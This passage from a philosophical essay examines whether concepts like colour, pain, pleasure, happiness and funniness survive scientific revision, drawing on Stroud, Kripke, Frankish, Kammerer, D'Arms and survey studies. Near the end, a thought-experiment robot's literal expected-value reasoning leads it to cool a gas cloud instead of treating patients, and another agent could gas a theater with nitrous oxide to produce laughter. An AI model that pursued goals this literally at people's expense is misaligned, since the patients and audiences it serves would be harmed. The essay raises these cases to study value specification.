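Stroud (2007), in *Dispositional Theories of the Colours of Things*, accepts that objects have powers to cause perceptions but doubts that anyone can use those powers to say what colours are. A successful account would have to specify the perceptions, the perceivers and the conditions without assuming that anything is already coloured in some other sense. It would also have to show that a thing with the specified power *must* have the colour, not just that it usually does. Yates's red′ is the experience people have when they look at ripe tomatoes. This description seems to meet the first requirement because it doesn't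 call the tomatoes red. But it is then unclear why a thing that causes this experience must be red, unless we already think of the experience as an experience of red. If Stroud's doubt is justified, we can't use the response to keep the concept of red after giving up the belief that things are red, because we need that belief to say which response we mean.

In *Perception and the Fall from Eden*, David Chalmers tells the history of colour as a story about the Garden of Eden, where apples were "gloriously, perfectly, and primitively red" and people were in direct contact with this redness. Then they ate from the Tree of Illusion and found that a thing could appear to change colour without changing. After they ate from the Tree of Science, they learned that a long chain of causes connects an apple to the experience of seeing it, and that nothing in the chain needs to resemble the redness they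 experience. They had no reason left to believe that apples were perfectly red. Chalmers thinks that our experience still represents the world as if it were Eden. But he also finds it obviously plausible that some of our experiences of red things are accurate, so in his view a concept may remain useful after we learn that nothing in the world perfectly matches it.

Boghossian and Velleman allow for something similar. They distinguish the claim that a thing *is* red if and only if it looks red in standard conditions from the claim that it *is to be described as* red if and only if it does. They accept only the second, as a convention that may be perfectly justified even if nothing is red. A shopkeeper who wants the red apples at the front can therefore go on as before, even if Galileo proved that no apple is red. But someone who valued the quality that apples seemed to have, not just their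 look, would have lost what they valued. Arbital's imaginary species faces the same choice between appearance and quality when it learns what heat is.

### Colours as ways of reflecting light

Byrne and Hilbert think that tomatoes are red and that redness is a physical property. They base this property on surface reflectance, as Pettit also suggested. A tomato has nearly the same reflectance in a sunny garden, in a kitchen lit by a bulb, and in a closed refrigerator. Since metamers have different reflectances but the same colour, Byrne and Hilbert identify each colour with a *type* of reflectance, a large set of reflectances that look alike to human beings. They extend the definition to lamps and coloured glass by including the light that a thing emits or lets through.

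They accept that these collections would look like a jumble to a physicist with no interest in human vision. But they think a surface either belongs to a collection or doesn't, regardless of whether anyone is looking, so rubies would still have been red if people had never evolved. On this account, "red" is anchored to whatever causes the response, as Pettit and Jackson prefer, and it survived the scientific revolution much as "water" did.

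One objection is that reflectances lack the structure of colours. Purple is more like blue than like green, and orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, but you can't see this in graphs of their reflectances. Byrne and Hilbert reply that we see objects as having proportions of four basic hues, which they define in terms of the cones in the human eye. For example, a surface has some degree of red if, in light with equal energy at every wavelength, it would reflect light that stimulates the L cones more than the M cones. This recovers the structure, but it makes the definition depend on facts about human eyes. The surface would keep this property if everyone went blind, but nobody would have picked out the property without knowing about human cones.

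Boghossian and Velleman object that physicalism makes it too hard to know how things look. Anyone can tell at a glance whether two cushions appear to be the same colour. They argue that if appearing red meant appearing to have a certain reflectance, we would need laboratory research into what causes our experiences before we could be sure whether the cushions appeared the same.

The physicalist view also oddly implies that many of the people who disagreed about pure green are slightly wrong, despite having normal eyesight, because Byrne and Hilbert hold that a paint sample is either pure green or not. Most people would not agree on any one sample, so we have no good reason to believe that any particular sample is the pure green one. Byrne and Hilbert compare this to knowing that someone committed a murder without knowing who did. This may be acceptable in a theory of colour, but it would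 be awkward in a goal. An agent whose task was to make pure green paint would have a definite target that neither it nor its customers could identify. The dispositional account avoids this by defining pure green as whatever looks pure green to the customers, but then someone has to tell the agent which customers count.

### What people who are not philosophers believe

Whether Galileo refuted the common-sense view of colour depends on what that view was. Allen (2007), in *The Mind-Independence of Colour*, argues against a long line of Oxford philosophers, including McDowell, who took ordinary people to think of colours as powers to appear a certain way. One of them, Gareth Evans, held that we can conceive of a colour existing unseen only by imagining how the thing would look to someone. Allen replies that we think of a thing as keeping its colour while its appearance changes with the light,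 just as we think of a tilted penny as round although it looks elliptical. He contrasts colour with being funny, since being funny seems to be just appearing funny to a suitable audience. Galileo could have agreed with Allen about what people believe, and so could a physicalist, who would add that the belief is true.

In 2010, Jonathan Cohen and Shaun Nichols tested whether students in an introductory logic class favoured relationalism, the view that colours consist partly in relations to perceivers. In their story, a human called Harry says that a ripe tomato is red, and an alien with different senses says that it is green. Students could answer that Harry was right, that the alien was right, or that there was no fact of the matter. The last answer was meant to capture relationalism, and 47% of the students chose it. But 30.9% also chose it when Harry and an alien disagreed about whether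 a compact disc was round.

Roberts, Andow and Schmidtke (2014), in *Colour relationalism and the real deliverances of introspection*, thought that the number of relationalist answers about the shape of a disc pointed to a flaw in the study's design. The relationalist answer included the statement that different people have different visual experiences of the same object, which almost anyone would accept. Students who thought there was a fact but did not know who was right had no suitable answer. In their own survey of 129 people, Roberts and colleagues replaced the alien with a second person, Alex, and specified that he and Harry both had normal eyesight and were looking from the same place in typical light. They then asked whether there was "an absolute fact of the matter" about the object's colour or shape, however it appeared to Alex and Harry. For colour, 72.3% agreed, and for shape,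 85.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among participants with postgraduate experience of philosophy, 64.7% of the 17 asked about colour agreed, and 92.9% of the 14 asked about shape. Perhaps philosophers learn from Locke to treat colour as less objective, although these groups were small.

The wording of the question affected the answers. When Roberts and colleagues asked 62 of the participants whether Alex and Harry could *both* be correct, 80.6% rejected this for shape but only 58.1% for colour. Roberts and Schmidtke (2015), in *Relationalism about perceptible properties and the principle of charity*, then asked 330 people without academic training in philosophy both kinds of question about more properties. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 10.

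| Property | There is an absolute fact | Both people are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Colour | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Sound | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Taste | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Likability | 4.4 | 8.1 |

When asked whether there was a fact of the matter, participants treated colour like shape, and taste like likability. When asked whether both speakers could be correct, they treated colour as more relative than shape. Roberts and Schmidtke suspected that participants were charitably looking for a reading on which neither speaker was mistaken. If so, a small disagreement should be easier to excuse than a large one. Participants did agree more readily that both speakers were correct when one said black and the other dark blue than when one said yellow and the other blue. The size of the disagreement did not affect whether they thought there was a fact about the colour.

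These results count against the idea that ordinary people think a thing's colour varies from one viewer to the next. They are weaker evidence against McDowell, who could agree that there is a fact about the tomato's colour however it looks to Alex and Harry. On his view, that fact depends on how things tend to look in general, not on what two people see on one occasion. Cohen describes relationalism as a family of views that differ on which perceivers and circumstances matter, and the surveys mainly tested one branch. Roberts and colleagues admit that people who agreed with their statement might still be relationalists in some broader sense.

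A later study, *Folk Core Beliefs about Color* (2019), bears more directly on the dispute about Eden. Roberts and Schmidtke tested five beliefs that Mark Johnston had proposed as central to the concept of colour. They surveyed 300 people recruited through a British university and 300 through an American online service, none with philosophical training. Almost everyone agreed that familiar things have their usual colours, for example that some tomatoes are red (94% in the first survey and 100% in the second). Most also agreed that seeing a coloured thing reveals what the colour is (78% and 79%). Fewer agreed that a thing's colour helps cause it to look that colour (66% and 59%).

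If seeing a colour reveals its nature, redness can be neither a reflectance nor a power to affect people, because nobody can tell by looking that it is either. Most people seem to believe that seeing does reveal a colour's nature, which supports Galileo's account of the concept, but almost all of them reject his conclusion that tomatoes are not red. The surveys do not show which belief they would give up if they had to choose. Roberts and Schmidtke acknowledge that widespread agreement does not prove a belief essential to a concept, and suggest that researchers could also ask about imaginary cases. People who have learned about wavelengths at school still call tomatoes red, which hints that they would keep that belief, but eliminativists can explain the usage as a useful convention.

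*The Metaphysics of Color* (Watkins and Shech 2025) defends the view that things have colours independently of how anyone experiences them, and describes it as a minority opinion. If the surveys are right, this is true among philosophers but not among the public.

### From colour to value

McDowell and David Wiggins hoped to defend other qualities in the same way as colour. Boghossian and Velleman mention the comic and "perhaps even the good". If being good is a power to win approval from suitable people, it should survive a change in physics as easily as the power to look red, provided the people are still there. A physicalist about value would say that "good" refers to an untidy collection of natural features that our responses led us to pick out. Things could then stay good after everyone had died, as rubies would stay red. But there might be facts about what is good that nobody could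 discover, like the facts about pure green.

A third possibility is that goodness is a basic property that nothing else explains. Macdonald (2015) defends this kind of view about colour, called primitivism, in *What is Colour?*. Primitivism matches people's descriptions of seeing colours more closely than its rivals do, but it gives no general reason to expect that a new theory of the world will be compatible with the property.

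The philosopher J. L. Mackie took Galileo's side about value. In his error theory, published in 1977, he argued that ordinary moral judgements include a claim to objectivity. Someone who calls cruelty wrong means that it is wrong whatever anyone feels about it, and that this gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whatever they want. Mackie thought that nothing in the world could make such a claim true. A property that could give people reasons regardless of their desires would be unlike anything else we know of, and we would need a special faculty to detect it. He also thought that moral disagreements between societies were easier to explain by their different ways of life than by some societies' failure to perceive moral facts. He concluded that moral judgements are false, even though people understand what they mean.

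Mackie's argument has two parts, an account of what people mean and the view that what they claim is false. Someone could accept the first part but deny the second. Simon Blackburn rejects the first part. As Macdonald explains, Blackburn thinks that judgements about colour describe things, while moral judgements express feelings. On that view, a person who calls cruelty wrong has not attributed to it any property that science might fail to find.

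The first part of Mackie's argument is also less convincing for some evaluative words than for others. In Roberts and Schmidtke's 2015 survey, people were much less inclined to think there was an absolute fact about how likable a thing was than about its colour. If they don't claim objectivity when they call food likable, Mackie's argument can't show their claim to be false, so "likable" is less vulnerable to it than "red". The survey did not ask about "wrong", which is the kind of word Mackie had in mind. An agent with the goal of serving people food they find likable could accept everything Mackie said and still pursue that goal. If its goal were to do whatever is objectively right, and Mackie was correct, the goal would depend on something that doesn't exist, like that of Tegmark's AI looking for souls.

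## Pain and pleasantness: when the response is itself what matters

On Locke's account, a tomato is red because it can produce a certain experience in people. A hot stove is painful to touch for the same kind of reason. Pain, by contrast, is itself an experience. In the basic equation, "painful" belongs on the left-hand side with "red", while pain is one of the responses that R can stand for. People who want less pain in the world usually care about painful objects only because they cause pain.

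Some of the difficulties with colour therefore disappear. With the chameleon, we had to ask how an observer would respond if someone turned on the light, but a person in pain is already responding. Stroud doubted that anyone could say which experience is the experience of red without first believing that some things are red. A person with a headache knows what it feels like without any such belief about objects. The scientific revolution also left the status of pain unchanged. Galileo explained his view of colour by comparing it to a tickle, which everyone takes to be in the person and not in the feather.

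### Heat and the feeling of heat

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, uses this difference to argue against philosophers who identify pain with a state of the brain. He begins with heat, which scientists identify with the motion of molecules. In his view, "heat" and "molecular motion" are both rigid designators, terms that refer to the same thing in every possible situation. So if heat is molecular motion, it could not have been anything else. Yet it seems that scientists might have found heat to be something else. Kripke explains this impression by saying that we pick out heat by the sensation it gives us. Something else could have caused that sensation, but it would not have been heat.

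Now suppose that scientists identify pain with the stimulation of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Again it seems they might have found otherwise. But Kripke can't explain this impression in the same way. He would need something that felt exactly like pain but wasn't pain, and anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. We pick out heat by an effect it happens to have on us, whereas we pick out pain "by its immediate phenomenological quality", or how it feels.

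Kripke illustrates the contrast by imagining God creating the world. God can create heat just by setting molecules moving. Making creatures who feel the heat is a separate task. God can create the stimulation of C-fibres just by making creatures with working C-fibres, but it seems that to create pain he must also let them feel the stimulation as pain, and not as a tickle, as warmth, or as nothing. If this is a further step, the stimulation and the pain are two different things.

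This makes pain look safer than colour or heat. If physicists gave up molecules, "heat" would keep its reference only if their new theory had something to replace molecular motion. Pain has no hidden nature of this kind. If neurologists found that C-fibres had nothing to do with pain, people would still be in as much pain as before.

The same argument also makes pain harder to identify. If Kripke is right, the concept of pain would be safe from changes in physics because it was never part of physics, and even a complete physical description of the world wouldn't entail that anyone is in pain. People can identify pain from their own experience, but an agent that knew only the physics couldn't tell which events in its model were pains.

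Many philosophers reject the argument. Joseph Levine replies in *On Leaving Out What It's Like* that our ideas can be perfectly clear and still fail to correspond to what is possible. Perhaps we can imagine C-fibres firing without pain only because we think about pain and nerves so differently. In that case pain may be a state of the brain, and an agent could find it there. But it would then have a physical nature, as heat does, and later scientists might describe that nature quite differently.

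### Pains that nobody feels

Kripke relies on the idea that whatever feels like pain is pain. Most philosophers also accept the converse, that there is no unfelt pain. In 1785 Thomas Reid wrote that pain, "when it is not felt, has no existence", and later philosophers have often defended this view as common sense. In *Unfelt pain*, Reuter and Sytsma (2018) tested whether it is common sense by running 17 studies with more than 1,600 native English speakers who had little or no training in philosophy.

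In one story, a factory worker called Sally burns her hand badly and takes a painkiller. When a doctor pushes on the hand, Sally shrugs and says it doesn't hurt. The next morning, when the drug has worn off, she shouts "Ouch!" Participants were asked whether there was a pain in Sally's hand during the first examination, even though she didn't feel it, and two thirds said yes. When Reuter and Sytsma reworded the story and the question so that neither suggested there was a pain to feel, 70.5% of 156 people still said yes. The table gives results for several of their cases.

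| Case | Participants | Accepted an unfelt pain |
|---|---|---|
| An injured patient absorbed in a film or a book | 31 | 90.3% |
| Sally after the painkiller (first version) | 67 | 67.2% |
| George Orwell, shot in Spain, before his arm began to hurt | 47 | 83.0% |
| Soldiers who feel nothing until the battle ends | 57 | 70.2% |
| A wounded soldier who dies before feeling anything | 97 | 67.0% |
| "Is it possible to have a pain that is not felt?" | 64 | 60.9% |

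Some participants may have been speaking loosely, as people do when they say that someone "has" a bad back on a day when it isn't troubling them. The case of the soldier who dies makes this less likely, because he never has a painful episode that the unfelt pain could be part of. But the answers depended on the wording. When Reuter and Sytsma asked 204 people how many pains are felt, the most common answer was "all", at 46.1%. When they asked 106 people how much of the time you feel a pain that you have, only 8.5% said all of the time.

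An earlier study that Reuter and Sytsma describe bears more directly on Kripke. Almost two thirds of its participants accepted that a person could hallucinate a pain, which means something could feel like pain without being pain. Reuter and Sytsma tentatively conclude that most people think of pain as a quality of a damaged part of the body. Other researchers have found that people switch between a bodily and a mental idea of pain depending on context. *The History of the Concept of Pain* (Goldberg, Reuter and Sytsma 2022) traces how medical experts came to define pain as an experience while the public did not.

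If "pain" means a condition of the body, it works much as "red" does for Pettit and Jackson. A feeling draws our attention to the condition, and physiologists can investigate what the condition is. But an agent that took "reduce pain" in this sense would see no point in giving Sally the pill, since the condition would still be in her hand. Sally wanted the pill to make her hand stop hurting. Kripke could restate his argument in terms of hurting and accept all of these results. From here on, "pain" means the kind that hurts.

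### Whether psychologists need the concept

Changes in physics may not affect pain in this sense, but it belongs to our picture of the mind, which psychologists and neuroscientists can revise. In a 1978 essay on why nobody could build a computer that feels pain, Daniel Dennett argued that no state can fit the ordinary concept of pain. People take pain to be awful by nature, and they think nobody can be wrong about being in pain. Yet some patients who have had morphine say they are still in pain but no longer mind it. Either they are right and pain is not always awful, or they are mistaken about being in pain. Dennett concluded that there could be no true theory of pain as we ordinarily conceive it. Valerie Hardcastle later reached a similar conclusion from neuroscience, arguing that several partly separate systems deal with injury and that talk of a single sensation of pain misdescribes them.

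Corns (2016), in *Pain eliminativism*, replies that these arguments at most give scientists a reason to stop using the word "pain". A word that refers to nothing has no place in science or everyday speech. But scientists may also have no use for a word because the things it refers to have too little in common, and then other people may have good reason to keep it. Botanists, for example, don't need the category "weed", but weeds exist and gardeners pull them up. In *Why pain is not a natural kind* (2017), Corns accordingly describes pain as real and ubiquitous. Some philosophers expect that if scientists abandoned the word, everyone else would eventually do the same.

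Even if Corns is right, an agent that thought only in terms of the latest neuroscience would have a problem like the diamond machine's. Its model would contain processes that deal with injury but nothing labelled "pain", and it would have to work out which of them its goal was about.

Dennett's puzzle also means that someone who wants to reduce pain may have to decide which part of the concept matters to them. The morphine has fully succeeded if they care about how much people mind the sensation, but it has not helped if they care about the sensation itself.

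### If felt experience is an illusion

Illusionists go further than Corns and deny that phenomenal consciousness, the private felt quality that experiences seem to have, exists. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) suggests how the illusion might arise. A harmful stimulus sets off a huge number of changes in a person's attention, mood, expectations and behaviour. The brain monitors these reactions and forms a simplified model of them, much as icons on a computer screen simplify what happens inside the machine. When people attend to their pain, they rely on this model and come to believe they have found a simple, private quality.

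Kripke says there is no gap between a pain and how it appears. Illusionists reply that there is a gap between the reactions and the brain's model of them. Premise 3 does not rule out their theory, because the theory could predict even people's insistence that pain has a private quality without including any such quality.

The philosopher Galen Strawson objects that if illusionists are right, nobody has ever suffered, despite disease, famine and torture. Frankish thinks this misrepresents the view. Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures. We can identify pain by pointing to examples, such as the state a person enters after a punch on the nose, and then disagree about its nature. Illusionists think pain consists of reactions and that people have been wrong to think there is anything more to it.

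On this account "pain" works much as "heat" does for Kripke, since people pick it out first and discover its nature later. Pain remains part of the world, but it loses the special protection Kripke gave it. Investigators could discover that the examples of pain had nothing important in common, as Jackson conceded they might with colour.

Pain could also survive but turn out to matter less than people thought. Kammerer (2019), himself an illusionist, makes this argument in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*. He imagines a man called Piotr who wakes every night in the worst pain imaginable, can't move or speak for an hour, and has forgotten everything by morning. This seems bad because of how it feels. Kammerer then imagines a physically identical copy of Piotr who has all the same reactions but feels nothing. The copy desperately wants his state to stop, so his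 nights may be bad too, but they don't seem *as* bad. If illusionists are right, however, everyone is like the copy, and real pain is less bad than we thought. To avoid this conclusion while accepting that felt pain would be bad in itself, an illusionist would have to say that something else about real pain happens to be exactly as bad as the missing feeling, which Kammerer thinks would be an "amazing coincidence".

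Frankish answers by asking how we imagine Piotr. He himself recalls the worst pain he has had and supposes that Piotr's is similar or worse. If illusionists are right, the state he recalls was a set of reactions, so he has imagined Piotr in the same state as the copy and merely described it differently. The copy seems better off only because we imagine him from a sparse description, "desires, judgments, etc.", rather than by remembering a toothache. Frankish also suggests taking away Piotr's reactions instead. Piotr would then be calm, free to attend to other things, and without any wish for relief. He would not even believe that he was in pain, and it is hard to see what would be so terrible about his nights.

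This reply won't persuade someone who thinks the remembered toothache had a private quality. But the question is what illusionists should conclude. They think actual pain lacks that quality, so they can't learn from memories of pain how much the quality would have added. Kammerer has since changed the emphasis of his view. In *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), he defends his claim that phenomenal consciousness probably has no special importance for ethics.

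Illusionists still have to explain how we know that pain is bad, given that they think introspection regularly misleads us about our own states. Frankish argues that pain is bad because it takes over a person's attention, disrupts their thoughts and makes them desperate for relief. People in this condition reliably come to believe that it is bad, and he thinks this reliability justifies the belief. It does so only if we already accept that such a condition is bad, but most people will.

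### Doubts about happiness

Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, has raised a doubt about happiness that does not depend on illusionism. He starts with the example of people who disapprove of betting, who may find it hard to keep caring about betting as such once they see that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet. Ngo suspects that many human values are similarly fragile. He thinks they grew out of rough rules for satisfying innate drives, which evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and that rough concepts tend not to fit into better theories. Happiness may partly be a signal that things have gone better than expected, which the brain uses to adjust behaviour. If so, deliberately making oneself happy conflicts with acting effectively. Ngo suggests that the concept of happiness may not make much sense to someone who fully understands minds.

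The comparison with betting is open to question. Buying groceries involves some uncertainty but much less risk than roulette, and someone who knows decision theory can still object to roulette. Happiness also doesn't always involve surprise. One person who replied to Ngo described being very happy while listening to favourite singers without being at all surprised by how well they sang.

Charlie Steiner replied differently, arguing that happiness, unlike the Tooth Fairy, is useful in models that help us understand people. If a future decision-maker switched to a model that left out happiness, Steiner would consider that a failure to respect his preferences, which include preferences about how others should model him. He added that human preferences don't exist apart from some model that represents them, so nobody can determine what people want by first choosing the "true" model and then using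 it to identify their preferences.

Steiner's reply depends on both a preference for models that include happiness and the fact that happiness helps to predict what people do. The preference alone is not enough, since a believer could equally refuse to accept any model of people that left out their souls, and this would not give anyone a soul. Predictive usefulness is not enough either, because a more detailed model might predict behaviour better without mentioning happiness. Steiner's preference would then be a reason to keep using the older model when deciding what to do, provided that happiness still fairly describes, at some level, what the detailed model contains.

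### What makes an experience pleasant

Pleasantness raises the same question that the morphine patients raised about pain. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who thought that pleasure was the only thing good in itself, probably took it to be a kind of feeling. But taking a hot bath and solving a crossword don't seem to produce a common feeling. Fred Feldman and Chris Heathwood therefore explain pleasure in terms of an attitude. In Heathwood's version, a sensation is pleasant if the person having it wants, at that moment, to be having it for its own sake.

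The Euthyphro contrast applies here too. Either we want the sensation of a hot bath because it is pleasant, or it is pleasant because we want it. If Heathwood is right, a sensation is pleasant because it stands in the right relation to a response, just as a tomato is red on the power account. In this case the response is a desire, and the sensation it responds to is itself in the mind. This view explains why a masochist's pain may not be bad for the masochist, and it implies that the morphine patients' sensations have stopped being unpleasant.

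Illusionism threatens pleasantness if pleasantness is a felt quality. It is less of a threat to desire, which we can describe by its effects on thought and behaviour. Kammerer thinks the most promising explanation an illusionist can give of why pain is bad is that we dislike it, but he suspects that people find this convincing only because they imagine a dislike that itself feels like something. To show this, he describes a third man, Andrei, who for one hour each night feels nothing but bliss while his brain and all his reactions are exactly like Piotr's. If dislike is what makes Piotr's nights bad, and dislike is only a pattern of reactions, then Andrei is as badly off as Piotr. Kammerer finds that very hard to believe. An illusionist can answer that nobody could be in Andrei's situation, because felt bliss does not exist.

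Discoveries about motivation threaten the attitude account instead. *wanting and liking*, an online introduction to the neuroscience of reward, distinguishes what we feel driven to do from what we feel good about. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues have triggered one largely without the other in rodents. If neuroscientists found a state that made people prolong a sensation without enjoying it, Heathwood would have to either call the sensation pleasant or replace wanting with liking in his account. If he chose liking, it would be difficult to say what liking is without mentioning how it feels. Paul Churchland went further in 1981 and argued that neuroscientists might eventually discard beliefs and desires, as chemists discarded phlogiston. If they were right to, there would be no desires to make anything pleasant, but a felt quality, if there is one, would be unaffected.

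### A hedonist without experiences

Someone in the discussion of Ngo's argument imagined a robot that cares only about pleasure and pain, and then learns that nobody in its universe has ever felt anything. The robot's next action depends on what its designers meant by "pleasure" and "pain".

Suppose first that they meant felt qualities. The robot is then in the soul counter's position, acting for the sake of unlikely worlds that contain felt experience. This need not change its behaviour. If felt experience does exist, it probably exists in creatures with brains, so the robot should go on relieving what looks like pain.

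But there are other theories. Frankish notes that some philosophers attribute experience to fundamental particles. Say that the robot can either treat 100 patients, which is worth 100 if only creatures with brains feel anything, or cool a cloud of gas, which is worth 10,000 if only particles do and they happen to like the cold. Before the discovery, it gives the first theory a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.001:

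- *Treat the patients:* 0.99 × 100 = 99
- *Cool the gas:* 0.001 × 10,000 = 10

The robot then learns why human brains produce reports of felt experience when there is none. This removes its main reason for believing in human experience, so it lowers the first probability to 0.01. It never relied on reports from particles, so it may leave the second where it was:

- *Treat the patients:* 0.01 × 100 = 1
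- *Cool the gas:* 0.001 × 10,000 = 10

It now cools the gas instead of treating the patients. If it had taken particle experience seriously only as a way of explaining human experience, it would have lowered both probabilities, perhaps by the same factor, and kept treating patients. The designers probably didn't consider this.

If the designers meant attitudes, the patients still want their sensations to stop, and treating them is still worth 100. But the robot may have to count some new cases. A brain under anaesthesia may register an incision and in some sense be averse to it. People have usually ignored such states because nobody feels them, but the robot now believes that nobody feels anything. Kammerer points out that an account based on dislike makes it hard to justify a sharp difference between conscious and unconscious pain. The robot could still draw a line based on how widely the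 aversion affects a patient's thoughts and actions, though its goal doesn't specify where the line should go.

Frankish's approach gives much the same result as long as the designers taught the robot what pain is by showing it examples. If they instead defined pain as an irreducibly private quality, the examples can't help, because the robot has learned that none of them fitted the definition.

Finally, the designers might have agreed with Kammerer's suggestion that real pain is bad, but less bad than felt pain would have been. Suppose the robot now gives every pleasure and pain 40% of its former weight. The value of treating 100 patients falls from 100 to 40, and the value of treating 60 similar patients falls from 60 to 24. The robot's choices all stay the same, because multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change which is highest. As Kammerer notes, this holds only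 if the robot values nothing else. If it also values an old forest at 50, it would once have given up the forest to treat the 100 patients, but now it saves the forest, even though the patients' condition has not changed.

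## Funniness and fairness: responses that can be mistaken

An account of "funny" or "fair" that starts from people's responses has to explain how those responses can be mistaken. A whole audience can be wrong in thinking a joke is funny, and two people who are happy with how they divided some money can be wrong in thinking the division is fair. By contrast, people are rarely wrong about whether they have a headache.

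### Why laughter does not settle what is funny

Suppose a thing is funny if and only if people laugh at it in normal conditions. Berys Gaut points out that laughter can also express anxiety, derision or embarrassment, and that nitrous oxide makes people laugh at nothing. An agent that used this criterion to put on a funny show could fill the theatre with nitrous oxide instead of using comedians.

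Amusement is a better candidate for the response than laughter, since people can feel amused at a funeral without laughing. But McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, and Wright both suggest that amusement may already involve the concept of the funny. If so, an equation that mentions amusement may be true, but it can't explain "funny" to anyone who lacks the concept.

Amusement can also be misplaced. Shoemaker (2017), in *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, notes that someone who defends a joke talks about the joke. It would be strange to say that the comedian Carrot Top is funny because so many people find him amusing, and it makes sense to say that all those people are wrong. In an interview with Scarantino (2016), in *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, the philosopher Justin D'Arms described a party guest who is sincerely amused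 by the boss's joke and realises afterwards that it was weak.

People also miss what is funny because they are depressed or exhausted, or have heard the joke too often. Elijah Millgram used repetition to argue against the comparison between values and colours. A joke amuses nobody by the hundredth telling, so if funniness depends on our reactions, the joke has stopped being funny. By the same reasoning, the hundredth massacre would not be wrong if people had grown used to massacres. McCauley (2007), in *Red, Riotous and Wrong*, replies that the comparison was never with people's raw reactions. He cites David Wiggins, who wrote in 1987 that a feeble jest does not belong with what "a true judge would find genuinely funny".

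Someone could try to exclude the boss's guests and the exhausted by specifying normal conditions, as Wright did for colour with his cloudy noon, but Shoemaker finds it hard to imagine what the conditions for humour would be. King says in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory* that the trouble begins when we move from describing things to evaluating them. A person needs a working tongue with no toothpaste on it to tell whether a drink is bitter, but seems to need sensitivity and good judgement to tell whether a landscape is sublime, and nobody can say in purely descriptive terms what counts as good judgement. King adds that a great many normal people in normal conditions can be mistaken about what is beautiful, whereas it would be surprising if they were mistaken about what is red.

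### Merited amusement

McDowell and Wiggins therefore changed the equation. As Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, summarises McDowell's proposal, moral qualities are dispositions to elicit *merited* responses in appropriate people. A merited response is one that fits its object, and the object may cause other responses that don't. Applied to humour, the equation becomes:

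x is funny if and only if x merits amusement.

D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson developed this idea into a theory they call rational sentimentalism. It covers values such as the funny, the shameful and the disgusting, each of which goes with an emotion found in every culture. On their view, people who argue over whether it is shameful to back down from a fight are arguing about whether shame would be fitting, not predicting how anyone will feel, so no survey could settle the question. D'Arms mentions a gay teenager who has come to believe there is nothing shameful about being gay but still feels ashamed, because his family and society condemn it. If "shameful" meant "causes shame", his own feelings would be evidence against his belief.

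Some reasons to be amused are irrelevant to whether amusement fits. *Fitting Attitude Theory and the Normativity of Jokes* (Patridge and Jordan 2017) gives an example in which the comedian Jerry Seinfeld points a loaded pistol at Sarah Silverman and orders her to be amused. The threat gives her an excellent reason to be amused, but it doesn't make him any funnier. D'Arms and Jacobson think that moral reasons are often irrelevant in the same way. If someone makes a cutting joke about your friend, loyalty may be a reason not to enjoy it, but concluding for that reason that the joke isn't funny commits what they call the moralistic fallacy.

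Shoemaker argues for the merit account by asking what funny things have in common. His list includes a good impression of Christopher Walken, Laurel and Hardy failing to get a piano up a flight of stairs, a ketchup bottle that makes a farting noise, and Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*. One traditional answer is incongruity, but a Dalí painting is incongruous and may only baffle people. A more recent answer is that they are benign violations, or harmless breaches of some norm. McGraw and Warren, who proposed this theory, found in five experiments that harmless moral violations tend to produce laughter and amusement. Shoemaker replies that nobody laughs at going to bed without flossing, which is also a harmless violation.

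He expects any repair to rely on amusement again. Suppose the funny is whatever surprises us playfully. Shaving his whole head while his partner was away would surprise her harmlessly, but shaving only the front half would also be funny. He sees no way to distinguish the two surprises except by saying that the second is amusing. He concludes that the items on the list belong together only because they all merit amusement.

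This argument rests on the failure of the theories tried so far, and Berker's *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (2025) challenges the claim that any account of fitting amusement must appeal to the response. An intermediate position is also possible. Like Yablo's ovals, funny things might share some long and untidy combination of features that only a creature with our sense of humour would notice. "Funny" would then be response-enabled, and we would still expect Shoemaker to fail to find a neat formula.

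Any account of merit also has to allow for differences in taste. Patridge and Jordan cite evidence that English people prefer deadpan or irreverent jokes, while Americans like jokes with insults or veiled threats. Few people think either nation is mistaken. Patridge and Jordan suggest that a funny joke gives people a reason to be amused without requiring them to be, much as an overgrown garden gives its owner a reason to weed it this afternoon, though she may do something else. A person who stays unmoved by a good joke has done nothing wrong, though someone who never sees the point of any joke is missing something. People can still be amused without any good reason, as the boss's guest was.

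### What the word "merits" costs

Once the equation contains "merits", it no longer explains an evaluative word in terms of facts that a psychologist could measure. Suppose an agent has to choose which of two comedy scripts to stage, and correctly predicts that the first would amuse 900 people out of 1,000 and the second 300. If "funny" means "amuses people", the agent should stage the first. If "funny" means "merits amusement", the prediction isn't enough to decide, because the agent also has to know whether the 900 would be laughing at something feeble, and whether the 700 not amused by the second script would have missed its point or just have different tastes.

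D'Arms makes a similar point about danger. A rational alien that had never felt fear could know the size and probability of every possible harm, but would be puzzled that humans call some risks dangerous and not others. In D'Arms's view, two people who agree on the probability of concussion from heading a football can still disagree about whether heading is dangerous for children, because they disagree about how much risk merits fear.

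The obvious way to help the agent is to explain merit. D'Arms acknowledges that it would be circular to say amusement is merited when its object is funny. King sees two other options. A theorist can reduce merit to natural facts, such as the reactions of a well-informed person with a certain kind of brain, but this brings back the dispositional account and its problems. If the theorist instead leaves merit as a further, irreducibly evaluative fact, the theory will "only push the normativity around".

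D'Arms and Jacobson look for support in human nature. Olson (2023) explains in *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review of their book, that they defend an emotion such as anger by arguing that it reflects a deep and wide concern. A concern is deep if getting rid of it would be impossible or require great sacrifice, and wide if it shows up in many of our other commitments. Olson objects that fear of outsiders may be deep and wide too. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that critical reflection can discredit some human tendencies, but Olson asks why it could not also discredit anger. He finds that the nature of fittingness "remains obscure".

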